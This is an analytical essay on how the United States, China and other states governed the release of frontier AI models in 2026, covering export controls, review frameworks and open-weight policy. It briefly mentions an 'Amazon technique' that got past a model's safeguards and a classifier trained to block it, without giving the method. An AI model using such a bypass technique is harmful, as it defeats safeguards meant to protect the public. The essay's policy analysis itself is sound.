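Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in those weeks the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

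Anthropic also tested whether the Amazon technique had exposed anything new. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the chance that a rival would get the capability anyway (A in the earlier formula) was close to 1, and there was no realist case for recalling Fable 5 over it. A realist could still defend the order as a precaution, because officials did not know on June 12 whether the same technique would unlock Mythos's stronger abilities.

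### When access counts as an export

American export rules also apply to some releases inside the country. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a French engineer in its own office, this counts as an export to France, known as a deemed export. The June letter covered both the transfer of the models abroad and their release to foreign nationals.

Whether ordinary use of a chatbot falls under these rules depends on the meaning of "release". A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, which fits its older opinions on cloud software.

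The Commerce Department's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can transfer some of the original model's ability, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. If access lets a rival copy part of the model, it is reasonable to regard access as a partial transfer.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, which a computer produces from programmers' source code and people can't easily read. Engineers can sometimes recover the source code, with difficulty, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that if the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers one.

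That comparison is a strong interpretation of the existing rules but a weaker guide to what the rules should be, because distillation may be much easier than recovering source code and the stakes may be higher. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another approach, which would treat an individual answer as controlled technology if it contained what someone needs to make a controlled item. But the June letter required a licence for the models and did not mention particular answers.

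The letter had other weaknesses. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice from BIS telling one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it also applied to British and Japanese users. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Anthropic could have invoked an exception for software that is already widely available.

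These last two points put the government in a difficult position over Fable 5. If selling access doesn't hand over the model, nothing was exported. If it does, Anthropic had already handed the model to users worldwide, and the exception might apply. The exception would help Anthropic much less with Mythos 5, which only a few partners had.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving the legal question unsettled. In its November 2026 rule on remote use of chips, Commerce avoided that question by licensing the chips that go into a data centre, which are plainly goods.

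### Why published weights escape

American export rules generally don't cover technology and software published without restriction. A company that posts its model weights for anyone to download therefore takes them outside the rules, as programmers did with encryption code after 2000.

There is also the practical reason that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic could make Fable 5 unavailable worldwide within hours because every request went through servers it controlled, but nobody could have done that to a model already on thousands of private computers.

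The government could try to require a licence before publication. Bernstein's case would then matter again, although Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is uncertain whether weights are speech. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and hardly anyone can learn much by reading them. A court could easily decide that the encryption rulings don't extend to weights. Vagle still thinks any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections.

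As a result, the controls are strictest where they are least needed. The government can most easily restrict a company that runs its model on its own servers, but that company can also monitor users, add safeguards and shut the model off.

### De facto licensing

On June 26, OpenAI began a limited launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI waited twelve days for that approval, acting as though it needed permission regardless of whether the law required it.

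In mid-July CNBC reported that the government had begun using a programme called Gold Eagle to decide who gets early access to frontier models. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

The administration finalised its framework for reviewing models in early August and had still not published it by mid-October. According to three anonymous sources cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the framework covers the best American closed models and exempts open-weight ones. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published,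 and that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement de facto licensing. He made the case in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and returned to it in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). He argues that no single step created a licence, but that after the June directive every developer knew what could happen to a company that refused a request. He also worries that officials could secretly favour a political party or a company in which the president had invested.

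The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by June 26. Its agreement is useful because the foundation leans right and does not generally oppose the administration.

The critics seem right about early access, where officials approve the names on a list. The government's control over public launches is harder to judge because outsiders don't know what the framework requires or whether officials have refused a launch under it. A true licensing law would at least have published criteria and a right of appeal.

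The controls also limit which Americans may use a model, which neither theory does much to explain. Chinese dynasties similarly kept gunpowder from their own subjects as well as from foreigners. In 2026 the fear was of criminals and hackers, who can attack a power grid as easily from inside the country as from outside.

### The cryptography request

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

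The request has a precedent in cryptography. In the late 1970s the NSA feared that academic papers in the field would help foreign governments protect their messages. In 1981 a panel of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, and some did. The NSA's interest in cryptographic secrets has outlasted the Cold War and several changes in America's position in the world, so the agency's own culture may be a better predictor here than national culture or relative power.

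A realist has a good explanation too. A codebreaking method that rivals lack is very valuable, but it loses most of its value once published, because everyone replaces the broken code. Green and Long would expect a state to conceal such a method. But the United States relies on the same codes as everyone else and would also gain from fixing them quickly. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure and against slowing research, because discoveries are unlikely to stay within one country or a few companies.

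Only days before the Times report, Anthropic had published four papers on a different kind of cryptography, the lattice systems meant to resist quantum computers. So the companies were already separating findings they could safely publish from ones they couldn't. It is too early to say what the government will decide.

### Weighing the evidence

Since American culture is said to favour markets and free speech, one would expect the government to leave release to the companies. Given the American lead in AI, one would expect the government to guard the best models and perhaps share them with allies. The record is mixed, partly because the government treated different things differently.

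| What was at stake | Culture predicted | Position predicted | What the state did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1990s | Release | Guard, then release as foreigners caught up | Guarded, then mostly released | For position, with help from the courts |
| Public access to hosted models, 2026 | Release | Guard from rivals, share with allies | Blocked all foreigners for 18 days, then allowed worldwide sales after a review | Mixed |
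| Early access to the strongest models, 2026 | Leave it to the companies | Share with chosen partners | Took over approval of partners | For position |
| Open-weight models behind the leaders, 2025–26 | Release | Release, since rivals have equivalents | Left them free | Neither gains |
| Cryptographic findings, December 2026 | Publish | Guard | Asked the companies to pause | Too early to score |

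The best evidence that a state's position shapes its policy is the change between 2025 and 2026. The president was the same and American culture can't have changed much, but the administration began to control access once a model could hack better than nearly all human experts, which raised the loss from release (L). The United States was already ahead in 2025, so its relative position hadn't changed either. Realism therefore explains the shift only if we count what the technology can do as well as who leads in it.

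The quick reversal in June looks more like a bargain than the return to principle that cultural theorists could see in it, because the government gained a lot in return for lifting the controls, including earlier access to Anthropic's next models. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce, drew on long experience of export control disputes to predict that Anthropic would most likely improve its defences until officials were satisfied. His forecast was better than anything either theory would have produced.

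Commercial pressure gave Anthropic a reason to cooperate and the government a reason to relent. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products at will. Reinsch argues that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to look for alternatives and other countries to build them, with examples including encryption, satellites and chips.

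A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The dispute might explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also had to limit its launch.

The voluntary form of the rules is better evidence of culture's influence. American officials asked for cooperation, as they had with cryptographers in 1981, when they could have sought a law, and they took care to deny that they were licensing anything. As with Japan's arms exports, culture may have influenced the government's description of its policy more than the policy itself. A simpler explanation for the voluntary form is that Congress had not passed a law requiring review, and the president could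 not create one by order.

Both strategic culture and realism can explain the open-weight exemption. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model on December 3, 2026, and trailed the best public closed models by about six months, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* A Chinese open-weight model was ahead of it, so Ergo's release gave China little that it lacked. Just Security has published the strategic argument that ending such releases would push universities and start-ups around the world towards Chinese models. Tech Policy Press has published the opposing argument that open models should be reviewed like any others, since their ordinary use carries similar risks.

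An American company that wanted to publish the weights of a model as strong as Mythos 5 would be a decisive case, but none of the leading laboratories has tried. They keep their best weights private because they earn money by selling access, so the government has never had to choose between its stated support for open models and its lead in AI.

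## Frontier AI release in China and other states behind the leader

Unlike the leading American laboratories, several Chinese companies have tried to publish the weights of their best models, so Beijing has had to decide whether to allow it. It mostly left the companies alone until late 2026. In October it proposed written rules that show in some detail what Chinese officials want to keep in the country.

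### From the 2017 plan to Xi's speech

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. "Open source and openness" was one of its four basic principles. The drafters mainly wanted Chinese companies, universities and institutes to share software and results, and the same principle called on civilian and military researchers to use each other's work. As Webster points out, the drafters could not have had chatbots in mind, because Google researchers had only just published the paper that led to large language models.

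Companies then gave the phrase its present meaning. Alibaba began publishing Qwen models in 2023, and DeepSeek published its 671-billion-parameter V3 model in December 2024. By February 2025, the ten best open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, all appeared to build on Qwen, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. In July 2026, an official at the industry ministry said Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026). That figure overstates the number of users, since automated systems often download the same model many times.

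The government gave mixed signals that month. Reuters reported on July 7 that officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. Officials were also considering making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak a company's private model, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). On July 17 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. The industry ministry announced its download figure on July 20, and on July 21 the Financial Times reported that regulators led by the commerce ministry were asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu how to limit transfers overseas (Trivium China, *China is still mulling model controls*, 2026).

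Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and had not yet settled the balance between them. Webster disagrees with observers who took Xi's line about open source as a decision in favour of open weights. Xi offered four views on AI, and openness was only the first. The second was that countries should be more aware of risk and keep AI secure and controllable, and Xi closed by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. In Chinese official usage, "control" can mean much more than human control of a rogue system.

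### What the draft catalogue covers

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's export catalogue, which has two lists. As CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains, nobody may export a technology on the first list, while technologies on the second are subject to restrictions, which in practice means the exporter needs a licence. The draft would add 14 technologies to the banned list and 26 to the restricted list. Of these 40, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the ministries' own notice, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), *Announcement No. 48*. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps.)

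These are the main provisions for AI models and agents:

| What a company wants to export | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| A high-performance agent designed for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Banned |
| Technology that uses AI to write and vary malicious code | Banned |
| A model trained on China's "important data" | Licence |
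| The core technology of a very large or world-leading model | Licence |
| A restricted model installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| A restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| A new open release | Automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | No control |
| Use of a restricted model through an app, a website or another program | No control |

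The Chinese terms are narrower than those in English-language reports, which described the first ban as covering models trained on sensitive national data. China's 2021 Data Security Law defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests, and ranks important data one grade lower. A model trained on ordinary web pages would presumably fall under neither rule, even if many of the pages were Chinese.

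A model counts as very large or world-leading if it meets any one of three conditions, according to Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or its abilities rank in the world's top ten. The first condition requires a great deal of computing. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs typically get perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand such chips would therefore need

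10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. The Horinger data centre, with the equivalent of some 81,000 of these chips, would need about five weeks.

The top-ten condition is unusual because it depends on what competitors do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the size limit, but Rong says it ranks in the top ten. A model could also drop out of the ranking without changing. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said officials would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. So the draft makes a company's freedom to export depend partly on relative position, the factor realists emphasise.

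Exemptions for open models remove much of this control. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Rong adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and thinks the new rules would hardly affect the published versions of the first two. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption does not cover it.

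The draft would therefore make it easier to publish a model than to install a private copy abroad. If a German carmaker wanted to run a restricted Chinese model with secret weights on its own servers, the developer would have to apply for a licence, which officials could refuse. If the developer published the weights, it would get an automatic licence, and the carmaker could download them. The commerce ministry says open releases can essentially go ahead as soon as the company reports them.

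The American diffusion rule of January 2025 likewise exempted published weights and used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Two governments with very different political traditions wrote nearly the same rule, probably because neither could recall weights once a company had published them. But the American rule sorted countries into groups with different restrictions, whereas the Chinese ministries say theirs targets no particular country. The Chinese rules would still involve a little selective sharing, because members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes, would get easier terms.

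The ministries' explanation does not make clear how the draft would apply to strong general-purpose models. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities, and such models can do both. If officials treated one as banned technology, the automatic licence for open releases would not help its developer, and officials could stop the release without changing the text.

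### Registration and the releases that followed

The draft was open for public comment until November 15, but the ministries added a temporary rule that took effect at once and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, or whenever the ministry specifically asks. They must name the recipient, the country, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The rule also covers exports already under way, and each company must judge whether its technology is on the list (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026, gives the main points in English).

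*What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. English-language reports described this as approval, but neither the post nor the ministries' notice mentions approval. The ministries ask only for information. Still, the information gives officials a chance to object before a release, which they did not have when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

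Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, a week after the draft appeared, and published its weights on November 4. So the new rule did not stop a leading company from releasing its best model. Moonshot had made a different concession to safety by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the model's training. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the published model was still much better at hacking than any model Moonshot had released before.

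In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. Alibaba was already withholding weights before anyone proposed controls, so the launch does not necessarily show that Beijing had begun to restrict open releases. In February 2025, when Qwen dominated the rankings of open models, MERICS noted that Alibaba had not released Qwen 2.5-Max openly.

### How far behind China is

The gap between open and closed models is usually measured as the number of months since closed models first reached the open model's current score. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated that on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on a general index of benchmark scores compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap for hacking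 in October.

The two figures are compatible. Epoch AI published its estimate a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and the estimate covers only one skill, the one governments worry about most. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models the public can't use, such as the Mythos models Anthropic offers to selected partners. China would be further behind if they were included.

Evidence from the summer about Chinese models' hacking ability was mixed. RANE reported that GLM 5.2, an open model by Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. But Webster cites a joint American and British government assessment from the same month that rated recent top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive hacking. Finding a vulnerability is easier than using it to break into a defended network, which could explain some of the difference.

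For a realist, whether a state should release a model openly depends on how far it trails the leader. In the earlier formula, the value of release is G − L(1 − A). With the same invented figures (G = 3 and L = 10), release is worthwhile as long as A, the chance that the main rival would have the capability anyway, is above 0.7. For a model three months behind the American leaders, A is practically 1, so publishing it barely weakens China's position against the United States. India, Japan and Taiwan are also China's rivals and have weaker AI companies, so a realist might expect Beijing to worry about helping them. That worry should be small, because they can already buy access to better American models, and the weights they can get from Amazon's Ergo are only about three months behind Moonshot's in quality.

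### China's position compared across technologies

The draft also allows a comparison between technologies with Chinese culture, the ministries and the date held constant. It would ban the export of technology for making perovskite solar cells, a newer and potentially more efficient type. Global Times notes that Chinese companies lead the world in these cells. In July 2025 the ministries added several battery manufacturing technologies to the catalogue, which CSET read as a sign of confidence that China led in those too. In AI, where China trails, officials offered automatic licences for publication. This difference fits a calculation of relative position, not a general habit of secrecy.

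The comparison has weaknesses. Solar companies don't publish their production methods to attract users, so officials had no practice of openness to protect. The draft also covers some biomedicine in which China isn't clearly ahead. Yicai Global reports that the draft would ban transfers of ownership of Chinese cell and gene therapy platforms but let companies license them abroad. The aim there seems to be to keep ownership in China, whether or not China leads.

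Ownership also mattered in the case of Manus, which Rong thinks was important in bringing about the new AI controls. Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation less than two weeks after the deal became public, and in April 2026 the government ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. A Fudan University institute compared the manoeuvre to a bath in which the company washed off its Chinese origins before the sale.

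The response to Manus suggests that China releases its models but guards the ability to make new ones. Anyone can download a published model, but the engineers who built it, the training methods and the unpublished tools around it are much harder to copy. Meta, and so only the United States, would have got those. New rules on outbound investment, in force since July, cover where Chinese companies move their people and shares, while the catalogue covers their technology. The United States has a similar policy on chips, which it sells while withholding the machines that make them.

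The timing also suggests that the draft was not simply retaliation. When China restricted minerals, it usually acted within days of an American measure. The AI draft came more than three months after Washington lifted its June controls on Anthropic. According to Chan, it also came while the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. Yuyuan Tantian says officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year. It gives much the same realist reason as the analysts in Global Times, that China now has more advanced technology of its own to protect, and its claims deserve the same caution.

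### Company strategy

China's interest as a follower explains why Beijing tolerates open releases, but not why companies make them. According to MERICS, leading American companies kept their models closed, which left the open field to Chinese companies that hoped to win the attention of researchers and developers worldwide by publishing theirs. Webster adds that open release attracted investment and talent to start-ups and eased their shortage of chips.

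The differences among Chinese companies are useful evidence because the companies share a government and, presumably, a national culture. Alibaba, which can serve customers through its own large cloud business, publishes many Qwen models but keeps its largest ones closed, at least at first. This makes sense if the open models are meant to bring customers to its cloud. Moonshot, which had to stop taking subscribers in July because it lacked computing power, publishes its best models. Chip scarcity and business models fit this pattern better than any policy from Beijing, though Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and DeepSeek's V4 show that a company's preferences also matter.

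Pressure from investors could change these choices without any change in policy. Rong reports that DeepSeek's latest funding round had grown to 100 billion yuan and that Moonshot planned to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. Moonshot's shareholders will probably question why it gives away its main product. If Moonshot then closed its next model, an observer who looked only at countries might wrongly conclude that Beijing had changed its policy.

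The state's role is clearer than it was before October. In July officials were considering restrictions on open-weight models, but by October, after consulting the companies, they had chosen to exempt these models. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the text reflected many of the companies' concerns. Lobbying therefore contributed to the exemption, as it did to several American decisions about satellites and chips. But because officials had considered restrictions and rejected them, the exemption is much better evidence of a national choice than their silence about DeepSeek R1.

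### Development, security and the Party

Party doctrine is probably the closest thing China has to a lasting official belief about security. In 2014 Xi described development as the foundation of security and security as a condition of development. China's 2023 rules on generative AI likewise give the two equal emphasis. An official who follows this doctrine could not argue for openness regardless of risk, or for a complete ban regardless of the harm to development.

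It is a weak forecasting tool because almost any mixture of openness and control would satisfy it. It would have fitted both the October draft and a draft that banned open releases above a certain size. To predict policy from it, we need to know which risks officials would find unacceptable, and Webster considers two possibilities.

Webster thinks it unlikely that open models will help dissidents organise against the Party and so prompt Beijing to act, as many people expect. People in China have to verify their identity to get online and to use the large platforms, the state monitors what they post, and Chinese developers train some political discipline into their models before publishing the weights. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and a dissident who had it would still have to reach the public through monitored channels.

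Webster finds a cyber threat to Chinese interests more plausible. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego had made a similar point to Shen in July, saying that China might make the same calculation as the United States once open models became nearly as risky as Mythos. The draft is consistent with this view. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-written malicious code against power grids, defence systems and government networks, and the draft bans the export of that technology outright. On this account, the United States acted first because it reached the dangerous capability first. If so, a theory based on relative position must also account for the danger a model can pose to its own country even while it trails a rival's.

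Yuyuan Tantian argues that openness might be safe. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so open weights let many more researchers find and fix problems. This is true, but open weights also help attackers, who need only one working method.

### Culture on both sides

People have used Chinese culture to explain both secrecy and openness in AI. The prediction of secrecy draws on the same reputation as the legend that China banned silkworm exports, for which there is little evidence. Someone who relied on that prediction in early 2025 would have expected Beijing to stop frontier AI releases, and would have been wrong for nearly two years.

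Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that open source was more a cultural act than a commercial one, and that giving brought a company respect. He was describing a culture of engineers that American programmers would recognise. Phil Zimmermann, for example, also gave away PGP for non-commercial reasons. This culture may well explain why DeepSeek publishes so much, but it didn't begin in China and isn't a belief about force or threats.

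Johnston's three Chinese outlooks fit somewhat better. The October draft looks most like the work of officials who think in terms of power politics, because it allows the release of what rivals already have, though a few phrases come from the outlook that favours shared development. But nobody coded the commerce ministry officials' views before they wrote the draft, so this reading is not evidence for the cultural theory.

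The commerce ministry's Bureau of Security and Control issued the notice, and its job differs from that of the industry ministry, which celebrated the downloads. In July, knowing which of the two was drafting the rules would have helped a forecaster more than reading the Military Classics.

### France, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea

China is only one follower, and its rivalry with the United States is unusual. France, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea are also behind the leaders, but they are American partners with quite different political traditions. If being behind matters most, we would expect them to support open models too.

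The French state supported open models before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 an international group of researchers used Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and published the weights. The French start-up Mistral released its first model openly in September 2023, with the public investment bank Bpifrance among its early backers. Later that year France joined Germany and Italy in resisting strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and the final law eased some duties for open models. Mistral's later releases followed a pattern much like Alibaba's. In February 2024 it kept its strongest model, Mistral Large, closed and sold it through Microsoft's cloud. It published the weights of the next version that July, but only for research, and in December 2025 it released a flagship model that businesses could also use freely.

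The United Arab Emirates is the hardest of the three for a cultural theory to explain. It is a federation of monarchies with strict limits on political speech, yet a government institute in Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute, published the Falcon models itself. When the institute released Falcon 40B in May 2023, it at first wanted royalties from companies that earned more than $1 million with the model. Within days it dropped the demand and let anyone use the model free. The Emirates had no hope of matching American companies in sales but could gain a good deal in reputation. They also depended on Washington for chips, so they had a reason to look cooperative.

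South Korea made open release part of an industrial policy. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. The government supplied chips and data, and the teams were to publish their models for others to use. In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams. One was Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen that turns images into data the model can read. Korean officials wanted a model that used no foreign weights, much as Beijing wants data centres that don't need Nvidia.

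Alibaba had gained the influence a follower hopes for from open release, since a leading company in another country had built its product on Qwen. The Korean government's reaction shows the limit of that influence, because other followers can use the free model and still refuse to depend on it.

| Case | Culture predicted | Position predicted | What the state did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, open-weight models, 2025–26 | Guard, from its reputation | Release while behind | Left them free, then proposed automatic licences | For position, with company motives |
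| China, unpublished models and know-how, 2026 | Guard | Guard as it catches up | Proposed bans and licences | Neither gains |
| France, 2022–25 | No clear forecast | Release while behind | Backed open models and lighter rules | For position, but an easy test |
| United Arab Emirates, 2023 | Guard | Release while behind | Published the weights itself | For position |
| South Korea, 2025–26 | No clear forecast | Release while behind | Paid for open models | For position, but an easy test |

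For the Emirates, "culture" again means little more than a reputation. All four states were also behind when they chose openness, so the table can't show what any of them would do if it were leading. China comes closest to testing that. If it took the lead, officials could remove the draft catalogue's automatic licence for open releases without rewriting the rest.

Whether a company is behind may matter more than whether its country is. Meta, an American company, published the weights of its Llama models from 2023 while it trailed OpenAI, although the United States led the world. Its reasons were much like those of Alibaba and Mistral. A company that trails in selling access to its models has little to lose by giving them away, and doing so can hurt the leading companies. If this is the main reason companies release weights, government policy matters chiefly when it forbids them to, and none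 of these four governments had done that by the end of November 2026.

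## Forecasting what states will do with frontier AI

A theory can fit past cases well and still forecast badly. Anyone who works out what Britain's position predicted about textile machines already knows that Parliament lifted the ban, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. A stricter test is to fit a theory to some cases and see how well it predicts others. Political scientists have tried this with nuclear weapons, for which they have data on most countries since 1945.

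### Testing explanations on unseen cases

Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that earlier studies had identified as significant causes of proliferation, using extreme bounds analysis, cross-validation and random forests. Extreme bounds analysis estimates each variable's effect many times, alongside different mixes of the other variables. If the estimate keeps changing sign, the original finding probably depended on which other variables the researcher had included. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and checks its predictions against the rest. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts the cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, and can detect combinations of causes that a simple regression would miss.

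Few of the variables explained the existing pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions. In *Symposium*, a debate on the article, Nexon quotes Bell as saying that the ones that did better were pursuit or possession of other weapons of mass destruction, sensitive nuclear assistance and some measures of threat. Overall, the variables predicted little more than "an extremely simple model" could. The result for assistance partly supports Kroenig's finding that states that receive it are more likely to get the bomb. But Bell didn't test which states supply the help, which is closer to the question of who releases AI models.

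A variable can also predict an outcome without explaining much about it. A government that wants chemical weapons may want nuclear ones for the same reasons, so a chemical programme is a useful warning sign of a nuclear one but probably not its cause.

Researchers can easily find variables that fit the past. Even if none of the 31 variables had any connection with proliferation, there would be about an 80% chance (1 − 0.95³¹) that at least one would pass a 5% significance test, assuming the tests were independent. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so there are more variables than countries that succeeded. Analysts of technology policy can make the same error, because they can choose among position, trade, lobbying and culture after seeing what a state did.

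Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, mostly agree with Bell, who also concludes that a weak correlation doesn't prove a variable is irrelevant, because the measure may be poor. Solingen's theory is that governments seeking closer ties with the world economy tend to give up nuclear weapons. Statistical studies often use a country's trade openness to measure this aim, but trade figures would have missed South Korean president Park Chung-hee's choice of an outward-looking policy in 1964, when the country still traded very little.

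A defender of strategic culture could make the same argument, since beliefs about force are harder to measure than trade. That would excuse a poor result in such a test, but it wouldn't be a reason to rely on cultural forecasts.

Causes can also change over time. Kaplow found this by fitting models to one span of years, testing them on other periods, then shifting the span and repeating the test. This makes it harder to apply lessons from reactors to AI.

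### What cultural theorists have said about AI

Farrell and Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, expect culture to shape military AI at the level of organisations, nations and the world. They see early signs that the United States, Russia and China are developing and using it differently. They also think groups of states, and eventually most states, may come to share an understanding of what is appropriate.

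These claims are reasonable but hard to test together, because national culture can explain why two armies use AI differently and international culture can explain why they use it alike. To make a forecast, a theorist would have to say in advance which level of culture will matter, for which countries and by when.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London came closer to a checkable forecast in a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, though he called strategic culture "really slippery" and warned about stereotypes. He said it was not yet clear that China could compete with American AI over the long term. In his view, American AI had grown out of individualism, nonconformism and a fertile mix of public money, venture capital and universities, while China could get a long way by copying but would find innovation hard.

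Five years later, American companies still have the best models, as Payne implied. But Chinese companies' open-weight models are only about three months behind the best public ones. Chinese companies have also produced new methods, such as GRPO, a training technique that DeepSeek published in 2024 and researchers elsewhere adopted. The remaining gap is weak evidence that culture matters, because China's shortage of chips would produce a gap anyway. Payne gave no date or measure for the doubt, so nobody can score it exactly.

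*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) provides a partial check on the claim about Russia and China. It compares what Chinese and Russian military writers said about AI between 2014 and 2024, using sources in the original languages. It reports that the United States, China and Russia share basic ideas about modern war, including the importance of information and precision weapons, partly because each studies the others' wars. The three differ over how much weight to give ground, naval and air defence forces, and the paper says that geography and resources usually account for such differences. This explanation is closer to realism than to strategic culture, although the paper also warns officers that an adversary may use AI in ways shaped by its culture.

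*Multi-layered discourse shaping military AI*, Beerlink's University of Tartu thesis, tests whether culture or realism better explains how states use military AI. Realists would expect any country with enough resources to develop it. Beerlink chose Britain and Germany as countries in similar positions. The thesis analyses how each talks about the technology and judges how widely each used it from the number of applications, expert assessments, and official policies and doctrines. Germany's debate was cautious and its use limited, while Britain embraced the technology and used it extensively. Beerlink concludes that norms and identity explain the difference better than realism does.

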